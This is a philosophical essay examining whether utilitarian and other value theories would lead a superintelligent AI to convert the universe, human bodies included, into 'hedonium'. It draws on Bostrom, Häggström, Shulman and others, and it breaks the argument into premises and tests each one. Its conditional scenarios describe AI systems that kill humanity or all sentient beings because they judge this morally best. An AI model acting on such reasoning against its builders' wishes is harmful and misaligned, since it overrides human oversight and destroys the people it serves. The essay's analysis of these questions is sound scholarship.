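# Does Morality Require Converting the Universe into Maximally Happy Minds?

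## The argument for conversion and the premises it needs

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, no matter whose it is. Its classical form, hedonistic utilitarianism, identifies welfare with pleasure minus suffering. Philosophers mostly discuss such theories in relation to human choices between laws, charities or medical treatments, but a vastly more powerful agent could also take planets and stars apart and rebuild them as whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per unit of resources. Writers on the subject call such matter hedonium. Humans would not survive, since the raw material would include their bodies and what they live on. Conversion is the more general term for turning all accessible matter into whatever arrangement a moral theory ranks highest, whether or not that is hedonium.

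### Bostrom's case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while considering what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. One candidate was to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. In favor of this, Bostrom pointed out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and a much better thinker might do better.

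The AI might find an answer that is very bad for its builders. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the central passage from Bostrom in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom supposed that an act is right, and even permissible, only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that acted on this theory might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Running an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die." Bostrom added that people would lose more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

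In a passage reproduced under the title *Science AMA series*, Bostrom (2014) describes what the AI might build. It would first make computronium, matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not need. These might include memory, sensory perception, executive function and language, leaving little besides reward circuitry. The AI might also simulate that circuitry coarsely, without the detail of individual neurons, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. In the book, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear how desirable the result would be. He also warned that if the AI had a mistaken criterion for pleasure, it could fill the universe with computation that nobody experiences.

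Softening the instruction may not help. Bostrom considered an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection, provided that the act is morally permissible. This leaves humanity many options if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but almost none if only the act with the best consequences is permissible, in which case the AI would again produce hedonium. He saw the same risk in telling an AI to do whatever people have most reason to ask of it, since some philosophers hold that a person always has most reason to do what is morally best.

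The argument is conditional. Bostrom did not claim that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and he wrote that he would himself be inclined to set aside a galaxy for humans. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, restates the case as a conditional and adds three premises that would have to hold before an AI with some unrelated goal turned to conversion for moral reasons: there is an objectively true morality (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it (a form of moral cognitivism), and knowing it compels the agent to act on it (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Bostrom's AI needs somewhat less, because its builders have already given it the aim of acting rightly, so moral knowledge does not have to motivate by itself. These premises concern whether an AI would act on the true morality.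 Whether that morality would favour conversion depends on the premises inside hedonistic utilitarianism, and on one premise about what kinds of mind are possible.

### Six premises

Hedonistic utilitarianism combines several claims, and a person can reject one of them and keep the rest. Taken apart, the argument for conversion looks like this:

1. The right act is the one, among those available, that has the best outcome.
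2. Value is agent-neutral and additive: it gives everyone the same reason to promote it, and each life or region contributes to the total independently of the others.
3. Only welfare has value in itself.
4. Welfare is pleasure, and suffering counts against it.
5. Designed minds yield more pleasure per unit of resources than humans do.
6. An existing person or thing can give way to something at least as good without any loss of value.

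It follows that an agent able to turn all accessible matter into such minds ought to do so. Suppose that a unit of resources yields $h$ units of pleasure when it supports human life and $k$ units when it supports a designed mind, with $k$ greater than $h$. Every unit that the agent moves from humans to designed minds, including the last, raises the total by $k - h$. The agent therefore has no reason to stop while any humans remain, even if it has nothing against them. The suffering that the change causes counts against it, but a capable agent could presumably keep that suffering small, and it happens once, whereas the extra pleasure continues for as long as the resources last.

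The premise about right action turns a ranking of outcomes into a duty. Someone who thinks killing is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome can accept every other premise and still forbid the AI to proceed. They would agree that the hedonium universe is better, but hold that nobody may kill to bring it about. A ban on killing also doesn't obviously stop the AI from converting all the galaxies where nobody lives.

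When a girl falls ill, her recovery has agent-neutral value, meaning that anyone who can help has a reason to do so. Her father has a further reason to help because she is his daughter. A stranger does not share this reason, and philosophers call this sort of value agent-relative. Many people's attachment to humanity resembles the father's reason, because humanity is *theirs*. If humanity matters only in this way, humans may have good reason to resist conversion while an impartial agent has no reason to spare them. It is less clear what follows for an AI that acts on behalf of humans, but it might take over their reasons, much as a lawyer takes over a client's. If some value is agent-relative, there may be no single best universe for every agent to aim at.

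If only welfare counts, things such as forests, species and paintings matter only insofar as they make some being's life go better. Adding up welfare across all lives, including lives the agent creates, gives what philosophers call the total view, on which an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, no matter whose welfare it is.

Hedonism is only one theory of welfare, and a powerful agent maximizing welfare would aim at something different under each theory. The theories disagree, for example, about a mathematician who spends a miserable winter on a proof and finishes it in spring. Hedonism implies that the winter made her life worse and that only the pleasure she later takes in the proof can make up for it. Desire theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, so the finished proof counts in her favour because she wanted it. An objective-list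 theory holds that several things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life go well whatever the person feels about them, so the proof would count even if she had stopped caring about it. Perfectionism holds that welfare consists in developing the capacities that belong to a being's nature, so the months of hard reasoning may themselves have been good for her, even if she was miserable.

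The replacement premise is separate from the claim that pleasure should be summed, even though a sum does not depend on whose pleasure it counts. One could measure welfare by pleasure, add it up across everyone who already exists, and give no credit for pleasure in newly created lives. On that view, new minds could not make up for the death of every human, however happy they were. One could also hold that an existing person or an old city has value as that particular thing, which even a better substitute would not preserve. The replacement premise excludes both views. It is also the premise that bears most directly on humans, because without it one could rank hedonium above human life as a use of empty space and still object to destroying human life to make room for it.

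### The empirical premise

Whether designed minds could produce pleasure more efficiently than humans is an empirical question rather than an ethical one. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, and they spend much of their energy on things that have little to do with pleasure. A designer who cared only about pleasure per kilogram per second, which is how Häggström measures hedonium, could hardly do worse and would probably do much better. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

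Hedonium as Bostrom described it runs on computers, so it requires that computers can have experiences. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with backgrounds in digital-minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that they will ever exist, and 50% that they will exist by 2050. Only eight of the 66 people who estimated whether digital minds will ever exist gave a probability below 50%.

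Many participants reasoned that experience seems to depend on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. Sceptics doubted that link, or thought that experience might require living tissue. If the sceptics are right, this is a smaller problem for the argument than it seems, because the premise is about designed minds, which need not be digital. An agent that found only biological tissue capable of pleasure could grow that tissue.

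Caviola and Saad also asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive on balance. They had participants assume that the first such mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, and rate the collective welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20% of those who answered expected a negative balance. The optimists thought that developers might design for happiness, or that contented systems would sell better. Reasons for pessimism included neglect of welfare in design and suffering during training.

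These numbers deserve limited weight. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. The breakdown by profession is consistent with this: the digital-minds researchers gave a median probability of 50.5% for digital minds by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15%, although there were only seven forecasters. The welfare question also covers different minds from those in Bostrom's case. It asks about minds that exist ten years after the first one, most of them probably built by companies. Hedonium is by definition as pleasurable as a designer can make it, so it could be extremely happy even if a pessimistic forecast about those other minds is right.

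The argument does need *some* arrangement of matter to contain more pleasure than suffering. Häggström imagined a case where this premise fails because every sentient being has more suffering than pleasure, and evolution has deluded people about their own happiness. The largest possible sum is then zero, which only a world without sentient beings can reach. An AI that had discovered this would set about exterminating all of them. The moral theory is the same as in Bostrom's case, and only the factual premise about the balance of pleasure and suffering differs.

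### Why additive value leads to one arrangement everywhere

Nothing so far explains why the agent would build the same thing over and over again. That comes from additivity. Divide the accessible universe into $n$ regions with similar resources, and let $v(a)$ be the value that an arrangement $a$ would have in any one of them. If each region contributes independently, the value of the whole is a plain sum:

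$$V(a_1, \dots, a_n) = v(a_1) + v(a_2) + \dots + v(a_n)$$

The same function $v$ applies in every region, because the regions are alike and agent-neutral value does not depend on where something is or whose it is. Let $a^*$ be an arrangement with the highest $v$. No term in the sum can exceed $v(a^*)$, so the total cannot exceed $n \cdot v(a^*)$, and the agent reaches that total by putting $a^*$ in every region. If one region holds anything worse, the total falls by the difference, and the other regions cannot make up for it because they are already at their maximum. If two arrangements tie for the highest value, the agent may mix them, but the mixture is no better than either one alone.

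Suppose there are two regions, and each can hold a human civilization worth 3, a designed civilization of varied non-human minds worth 8, or hedonium worth 10. The numbers are arbitrary. The third column of the table adds the two regions' values. The last column also adds 5 whenever the regions hold different things, as a simple way of giving up independence.

| One region | Other region | Plain sum | Sum with 5 extra if the regions differ |
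|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | Hedonium | 20 | 20 |
| Hedonium | Designed civilization | 18 | 23 |
| Designed civilization | Designed civilization | 16 | 16 |
| Hedonium | Humans | 13 | 18 |
| Designed civilization | Humans | 11 | 16 |
| Humans | Humans | 6 | 6 |

If the values of the two regions are simply added, filling both with hedonium gives the highest total, 20. An agent deciding what to put in the second region need not know what is in the first, because hedonium adds 10 there either way and the alternatives add 8 or 3. This reasoning fails once the value of one region depends on what the other contains. With the extra 5, the best universe contains two different things.

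Häggström applied the same independence assumption to Bostrom's idea of leaving one galaxy to humans. He reasoned that if two plans differ only in that galaxy, we should compare them only by what happens there. But hedonism doesn't by itself imply independence. Bostrom noted that it leaves open whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. If they don't, the second region of identical hedonium is worth less than 10, and perhaps nothing.

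The derivation also leaves open how big a region is. A region has to be large enough that nothing of value depends on what lies across its border. If pleasure is the only good, a region can be as small as the smallest system capable of pleasure, and the universe becomes an enormous number of tiny identical minds. If friendship is a good, the smallest region must hold at least two minds. If a civilization's history is a good, a region may have to be the size of a planet or a galaxy. Repetition at that scale would look far less bleak to the inhabitants, who might never notice it. The proof still implies repetition in these cases because it doesn't assume that $v$ measures pleasure.

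### Three questions for a theory of value

Most people who dislike the hedonium universe object to hedonism. They think there is more to a good life than feeling good, and they may well be right, but that would not show that humans are safe. To see what an objection establishes, it helps to ask separately whether the theory favours hedonium, whether it favours conversion into some other non-human optimum, and whether it ranks a world that keeps humans as the best one.

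A "no" to hedonium leaves the other questions open because humans are not the only alternative to it. If we remove hedonium from the table because pleasure alone is worth nothing, and return to the plain sum, the best universe is two copies of the designed civilization, with a total of 16 against 6 for humans in both regions. Giving up hedonism changes what $v$ measures, but the agent still maximizes, value still adds up, and whatever exists can still be replaced by something better. The agent therefore looks for the arrangement that best produces the new good, whether knowledge, friendship or satisfied desire. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this were humans, since natural selection did not shape them to maximize any of these goods.

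Giving up additivity does not settle the matter either. In the last column of the table, the extra 5 means that hedonium no longer fills both regions, but the other region goes to the designed civilization, which is just as different from hedonium as humans are and worth more in itself. On the plain sum, humans would keep their region over hedonium only if something that no substitute could supply added more than 7 to its value. The particular value of the people alive now might be like that, but they live in only one of the two regions. If their presence adds 8 to it, the best universe has humans in that region, worth 11, and hedonium in the other, worth 10, for a total of 21. A theory can thus rank a world that keeps humans as the best one and still favour hedonium for nearly everything else.

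## What hedonism and desire theories would fill the universe with

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He thought utilitarians would have to feed everyone to such a monster. The monster need not be very happy to begin with. If it gains more from another loaf of bread than a starving person would, however many loaves it has eaten, then giving it all the bread produces the most welfare.

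The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but pointed out that a huge population could have a similar effect. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, discusses both possibilities. They use the term "super-beneficiaries" because they find the word "monster" potentially offensive. They describe nine ways digital minds could surpass humans, and think at least one will probably work.

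Copying is the easiest way for digital minds to surpass humans in total well-being, since anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), objects that this confuses total well-being with efficiency. Digital minds might have more well-being in total than humans because there are more of them, even if they are no more efficient at producing it, individually or as a group.

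It also matters morally whether one being outweighs us or many together do. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell attributes the distinctive force of Nozick's case to the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests trump everyone else's. Few people find it absurd that the interests of a million outweigh those of one, so this objection doesn't obviously apply to hedonium if it consists of a vast number of minds.

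Chappell also suspects that nobody can really imagine Nozick's monster, because there may be a limit to how well a single life can go. It seems irrational to give up fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred good years and instant death, which suggests that the second fifty add less than the first. He then changes the case so that the monster starts out in terrible agony, because agony has no such limit. If the resources belong to nobody, giving them all to this monster seems right to him, even though it is only one individual. His second explanation of the difference is that people care more about helping those who are badly off. That would count against conversion even with many beneficiaries, since conversion takes everything from humans to benefit minds that are already blissful. But a plain sum of welfare gives no extra weight to the badly off.

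### How designed minds could get more pleasure from the same resources

Digital minds would need no food or housing, and they would not age. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Using that energy for the human would then produce more welfare only if a month of digital life contained less than 1/120 as much welfare as a month of human life. Digital minds as happy as humans would yield 120 times as much welfare from the same energy, and minds a tenth as happy would yield 12 times as much. At that rate, the energy that sustains eight billion humans could sustain 960 billion digital minds for the same period.

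The ratio is hypothetical, and Mathers complains that the paper gives little evidence that digital minds would take fewer resources to maintain. But the example concerns whole minds, and a designer of hedonium could save far more resources by leaving out most of what a humanlike mind contains.

Each of the ten minds is a super-beneficiary, because it gets a month of life from 1/120 of the energy that a human needs. Yet its life need be no better than a human's, and it gains no more than a human would from staying alive. They outweigh the human only together. Copying contributes nothing to the figure of 120, but it does prevent diminishing returns. A person who already has a good house gains little from a second one, whereas an agent that has given one digital mind all the hardware it can use can start another. Many of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the combined welfare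 capacity of digital minds to grow rapidly. (Whether an exact copy adds any value is a separate question.)

Shulman and Bostrom expect that humanlike digital minds could also think at least thousands of times faster than humans, since computer chips run at millions of times the firing rate of neurons. They hold that if such a mind lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, we should count a thousand years of well-being. But they also cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. If so, one mind running a thousand times faster has about as much pleasure per unit of hardware as a thousand slower minds. Greater speed does let a single individual go on benefiting from more resources, which matters mainly to people who care about benefits to those who already exist.

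In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen doubts that an experience counts for more merely because it feels longer. One theory of felt duration is that time seems to slow down in a car crash because the driver's thoughts speed up relative to the events around her. But thinking faster while in pain surely doesn't make the pain worse for her.

On another theory, experience is a series of frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Mogensen finds only one explanation of why extra frames would make pain worse, which is that people may be briefly unconscious between frames, so more frames would fill more of the time with pain. If each frame lasts $x$ milliseconds and each gap $y$, filling the gaps can multiply the pain by at most $1 + y/x$. If the gaps are as long as the frames, the limit is a factor of two. A factor of a million would require people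 to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives.

Many people have the opposite intuition. Suppose that someone records all the activity in a woman's brain over her lifetime and replays it on a computer, once over decades and once in under an hour. She has the same experiences each time and cannot tell the difference, so both lives seem equally good for her. Mogensen rejects this inference, though he admits that he can't rule out a better theory of felt duration. He argues mainly about pain and conjectures that the same is true of pleasure. If he is right, a designer would have no reason to run a mind faster than pleasure requires, because the amount of pleasure would depend on how long it lasts in clock time.

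Designed minds could also spend more of their time in pleasure. Hunger regulates how much we enjoy food, libido regulates how much we enjoy sex, and we get bored of almost anything that goes on for long. A designer could remove these restrictions along with most suffering, a route Shulman and Bostrom call "hedonic skew." Humans might be able to change in the same way, but rebuilding an existing brain would probably take more resources than designing a new mind, and a radical change might destroy the person's identity.

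Mathers worries that a mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it and be unable to function. Different degrees of bliss might also not be enough to motivate a mind without any pain; Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* leaves this question open. These are serious problems for a mind that has to act, but hedonium doesn't have to do anything, and getting stuck isn't bad by hedonistic standards.

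### Pleasures as intense as the worst pains

The most speculative of these routes, "hedonic range", is to create pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. If stronger pleasures and pains produce stronger efforts to get or avoid something, natural selection should have set each at roughly the intensity that leads to the right amount of effort. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring. No meal or sexual encounter affects reproduction as much per second, since starving takes weeks and mating produces few children per minute. Selection would therefore have favored making the pain of burns more intense than the pleasures of food and sex. A designer would not be bound by these pressures and could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

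Shulman gave an earlier version of this argument in a 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which introduced the word "hedonium" and a counterpart for pain, "dolorium". By symmetry, he expected the best hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule as the worst dolorium produces pain. In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that there are far more ways for a body to be dead than healthy, and that pleasant states might likewise be rarer and harder to maintain than painful ones. Shulman replied that evolution had linked pain to malfunction in animals, and that artificial minds need not work this way.

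The evolutionary argument explains why humans would lack extreme pleasures if such pleasures are possible, but it doesn't show that they are possible. Magnus Vinding makes a related point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He largely accepts the claim about reproductive losses and gains, but suggests that animals may seek food and sex to relieve a craving, without any positive pleasure. The best possible state might then be one in which nothing disturbs the mind. If such a state is worth zero, no amount of hedonium is better than an empty universe. This wouldn't favor humans either, since their suffering would count against them and nothing in their lives could make up for it.

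Mathers has a different doubt, about whether designed minds could feel more intense pleasure than humans can. It is notoriously hard to say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's, and he thinks one of the best answers implies that every mind's greatest possible pleasure is equally intense. A commenter suggested comparing minds by copying a human brain digitally and altering the copy step by step, so that each change makes its experiences more intense. If this is possible, the final mind could have more intense pleasures than the original human. Even if Mathers is right, the argument for conversion still works, because a designed mind could spend its whole existence at the shared maximum, which no human comes close to doing.

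### How large the best mind would be

Minds could in principle range from something like an insect's, or even simpler, to one that does more computation than all of humanity. Larger minds cost more and presumably have more welfare. Suppose that a mind of size $s$ costs $C(s)$ and has welfare $W(s)$. With resources $R$, the agent can build about $R/C(s)$ of them, for a total of

$$R \cdot \frac{W(s)}{C(s)}$$

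The best size is therefore the one with the most welfare per unit of resources. The table shows what 1,000 units of resources would produce if welfare grew as the square root of the resources used, and if it grew as their square. Both formulas are made up for illustration.

| Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total welfare, square root | Total welfare, square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
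| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 32 | 1,000,000 |

If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, the agent should build as many tiny minds as it can, each only just large enough to have any welfare. If welfare grows faster, the agent should put all its resources into a few giant minds. A limit on how well one life can go, such as the one Chappell proposes, would weaken the case for giant minds.

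Human-sized minds would be best only if the ratio peaked at exactly our size, perhaps because of some threshold there. Shulman and Bostrom consider this an unlikely coincidence, except on accounts that define well-being in terms of human experience. Even if human-sized minds were best, they would not need a human structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as conscious as people with perfect eyesight.

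The best arrangement might not contain very happy minds. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's post, points out that hedonistic utilitarians want the largest sum of pleasure, and that many mild pleasures might add up to more than a few intense ones. If mild pleasure takes little enough energy to produce, the universe would fill up with minds that are only slightly pleased. Knutsson also doubts that talk of units of pleasure makes sense. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a subject can notice, but building a machine to register as many of these as possible might strike us as cheating. Similarly, before asking whether fear or pride takes less energy to produce, someone would have to say what a unit of each is. Without such a unit for pleasure, an agent could not work out what hedonium is.

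### Whether hedonism leads to bare bliss

Bostrom expected a maker of hedonium to keep little more than reward circuitry. How much it could strip away depends on what pleasure is. A hot bath and a good joke feel very different, yet both are pleasant, and philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

One answer is that all pleasures share a felt quality. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen defends a version he calls dimensionalism, which holds that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Just as there is no volume without a sound that is loud or quiet, there may be no pleasure without an experience that is pleasant. The designer would then have to give each mind something to experience, but a single unchanging sensation of warmth might be enough. The mind would not need to remember the warmth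 or know what it was.

Another answer is that pleasure is an attitude towards something. A grandmother who is pleased that her grandson has learned to swim must have some idea of what a grandson and swimming are. If all pleasure is like this, a maximally happy mind must be able to think about whatever pleases it, but that could be as simple as the fact that seven is a prime number, which could please it forever. A less demanding version is that a sensation is pleasant if the person who has it wants to be having it. The mind would then need only a sensation and a desire for it to continue.

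Perhaps the attitude must also concern something real. In the abstract of *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) argues that a process whose symbols refer to nothing lacks features of a process whose symbols refer to real objects, so copying descriptions of happy states across the universe might not create genuine happiness. A simulated grandmother might not really be pleased about her grandson if he doesn't exist. But the designer could connect each mind to something real that needs few extra resources, such as the chip it runs on, and make the mind delighted with that.

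Hedonism does not require minds to be this simple. In his 2012 post, Shulman left open the possibility that pleasure depends on memory, decision-making or the ability to reflect on it. He and Bostrom later suggested that a larger and "more conscious" mind might contain more pleasure even at the same maximum intensity. If a rich mental life yields more pleasure per unit of resources, a designer following hedonism would build minds with rich mental lives. The idea that the best minds would feel bliss and little else is a guess about efficiency, and it may well be wrong. Still, there is little reason to expect the most efficient mind to live anything like a human life.

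### Minds that want very little

Shulman's own objection to hedonism would apply to rich mental lives too. He would rather keep his memories, identity, knowledge and autonomy than have someone force pleasure drugs on him, and he wants to achieve things in the real world, not merely experience achieving them. A purely hedonistic theory counts such concerns only insofar as they affect pleasure, so Shulman thinks it can easily become hostile to people, supposedly for their own sake. He does not think counting their concerns is enough to make a theory safe, and he would oppose giving almost any form of utilitarianism absolute power.

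Desire theories do count what people care about, but a designer who can choose what a mind wants can choose something easy to provide. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. The universe already has fourteen stars, so the first mind has everything it wants as soon as it exists. An agent maximizing satisfied desires would have reason to build as many such minds as possible while keeping at least fourteen stars intact. Some writers use "utilitronium" for matter arranged to produce the most of whatever has ultimate value, and the EA Forum's *Hedonium* gives satisfied preferences as one example of such value.

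These minds might not feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind can have desires whether or not it is conscious, if desires are whatever, together with beliefs, best explains goal-directed behaviour. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if satisfying desires is good for those who have them, there is good reason to think some individuals with no capacity for consciousness have welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that there is significant debate about this. An AI following an unrestricted desire theory could deliberately fill the universe with unconscious computation, an outcome Bostrom feared an AI might produce by mistake.

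Many desire theorists already exclude malicious desires. Some also exclude unreasonable ones, such as the wish of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that the person endorse the desire, or that it come with joy, stress and the other feelings that usually accompany wanting something. Shulman and Bostrom think that a designed mind could probably meet all these requirements. It could want love, knowledge and achievement, endorse wanting them, and get close analogues of them in virtual reality using few resources. These requirements would make the resulting universe more attractive, since its inhabitants would have friends and projects instead of buttons, but humans would still be replaced.

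A stricter filter could exclude any desire that a designer implanted. Its defenders would then have to explain why desires that come from evolution and upbringing are better, since nobody chooses those either. They also can't disqualify a desire for being easy to satisfy. A child who wants only to play with her brother gets no less out of it just because he lives in the same house.

Building minds with extremely *strong* desires is harder, because it is unclear what would make one mind's desire stronger than another's. Economists represent an agent's preferences by a utility function $u$, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the agent prefers and allows for choices between gambles. If we replace $u$ by

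$$u' = a \cdot u + b \quad \text{with } a > 0$$

the agent makes exactly the same choices. Multiplying all its utilities by a thousand therefore doesn't make it want anything more. Some additional rule has to put different minds on a common scale.

Some rules for weighing desires give every agent an equal say. This prevents any mind from counting for more because its desires are supposedly stronger, but it may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person, and thermostats are much cheaper to build. Other rules weigh desires by their complexity or emotional intensity. Mathers observes that the paper offers little argument that digital minds would have stronger desires than humans on such a measure. A third approach gives weight according to bargaining power, which, as Shulman and Bostrom warn, comes close to "might makes right". The argument for conversion works even if the chosen rule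 doesn't favour designed minds, as long as their desires count for something and take very few resources to satisfy.

### What existing people want for the world

Many people have desires about the world beyond their own lives. A woman may want the forest behind her village to survive after she dies, and want people to walk in it. If such desires count, conversion frustrates them, even if the agent kills her painlessly and she never finds out. However, many desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life, since it is hard to see how the survival of a forest she will never visit again makes her better off. This restriction would exclude many of the desires that most directly support keeping humanity.

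Suppose a theory does count people's desires for humanity to continue. If it adds up satisfied desires, enough new ones can still outweigh these. Suppose all eight billion people want humanity to continue, and each of their desires weighs as much as a million desires for a pressed button. To outweigh them, the agent would need to create just over eight quadrillion minds that each want a button pressed. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, so an agent that captured its output could probably run that many. It could also create minds that want humanity to survive, but satisfying them would take more resources than pressing buttons, because the agent would have to support humans.

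What a desire theory would fill the universe with depends on why satisfying a desire is good. On one view, a satisfied desire is itself good, so creating more of them improves the world. On another, the things people want are good because people want them, so an impartial agent adopts people's aims instead of producing satisfaction. This second view protects humanity only if the aims that count are those people already have. Otherwise the agent can create minds with new aims and adopt those too. The aims must also still count after the people who hold them die, or the agent could eliminate an inconvenient aim by killing everyone who has it.

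Under both conditions, button-minds add no value, because nobody alive wants those buttons pressed. What the agent should build then depends on what people want. Most presumably want humanity to continue, but few have desires about galaxies that no human will visit.

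## What objective-list and perfectionist theories would fill the universe with

If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, as objective-list theories imply, then a galaxy of blissful minds that know nothing and have no friends lacks something important, even if nobody wants it to be different. Such a galaxy also falls short by perfectionist standards, because minds that only feel bliss hardly develop any capacities.

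### Whether anything besides pleasure counts

The best-known argument that something besides experience matters comes from Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked by stimulating her brain, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once plugged in, she wouldn't know that a machine was producing them. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they refuse because they care about actually writing the novel, and the best explanation of why so many people care is that actually writing it is good for them, then hedonism is false.

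Hurka explains in *Value Theory* that life on the experience machine lacks knowledge and achievement. Knowledge requires a mind to match the world, and achievement requires the world to come to match a goal in someone's mind. People on the machine have mostly false beliefs about their situation and never reach any of their goals. Hedonium could be worse in this respect, because someone on the machine at least seems to have friends and projects.

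The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In 2010 he reversed Nozick's case by telling students to imagine that they had been on the machine all along, and asking whether they wanted to unplug. When they knew nothing about their real life, 54% chose reality, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reports. Only 13% did if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. With 24 students in each group, the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. Still, if people cared greatly about reality, one would expect more than half to choose Monaco. In the abstract of *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard mentions risk aversion as another possible factor.

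Reversing the case also reverses the status quo bias, since staying on the machine is now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to eliminate that bias by asking students to choose for a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life on the machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5% said that the machine would be best for Boris, whereas only 16% of the 79 who read Nozick's original case would plug in themselves. Splitting Boris's past between the two worlds and choosing for a stranger each accounted for about 12 percentage points of the difference, and removing other distractions from the story accounted for 16. Weijers concluded that this fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

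Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would have much more fun on the machine, so someone could think that living in reality is good for him but that that much extra pleasure is better. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for Boris. Of the other eight, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

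The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. But people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A bigger problem is that Boris gave up nothing for reality in this version, so anyone who attached the slightest weight to reality, or merely thought it might matter, would choose it for him. Most people, then, seem to think contact with reality counts for something, but about half would give it up for enough pleasure, and an agent that builds hedonium can offer a great deal of it.

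### How much the higher goods count

Many objective lists include pleasure. If a theory allows enough pleasure to make up for a lack of knowledge, it may still favour hedonium. Suppose that a unit of resources yields 1,000 units of pleasure as hedonium, or 100 units of pleasure and 5 of knowledge in a designed scholar. The hedonium is better if a unit of knowledge is worth less than 180 units of pleasure. A theory is certain to rule out hedonium only if it holds that no amount of pleasure can make up for the missing goods, or that pleasure without them is worth nothing.

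Crisp (1997) tests the first of these claims with a story in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. You could instead live as an oyster, with only a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make that life as long as you like.

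If a year as Haydn is worth a million years as the oyster, the oyster's life becomes worth more than Haydn's after 77 million years. Many people think that no length would be enough. Crisp notes that the difficulty also arises for many non-hedonist theories, if they measure different goods on a single scale and add them up over time. If a list theorist gives Haydn's music an enormous but finite weight, the oyster's life only has to be longer to exceed his in value.

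Mill held that some pleasures are so much better than others that people who know both would not give up the higher one for any amount of the lower. On this view, the pleasure Haydn took in conducting a symphony at his own degree ceremony could be worth more than any amount of an oyster's pleasure. If hedonium's bliss is a lower pleasure, no amount of it is worth as much as one life like Haydn's. The oyster is an imperfect stand-in for hedonium, because its pleasure is mild and hedonium's might be more intense than anything a human has felt. People may be reluctant to choose the oyster's life partly because it seems dull. But Mill's claim, as Crisp interprets it, covers lower pleasures of any intensity.

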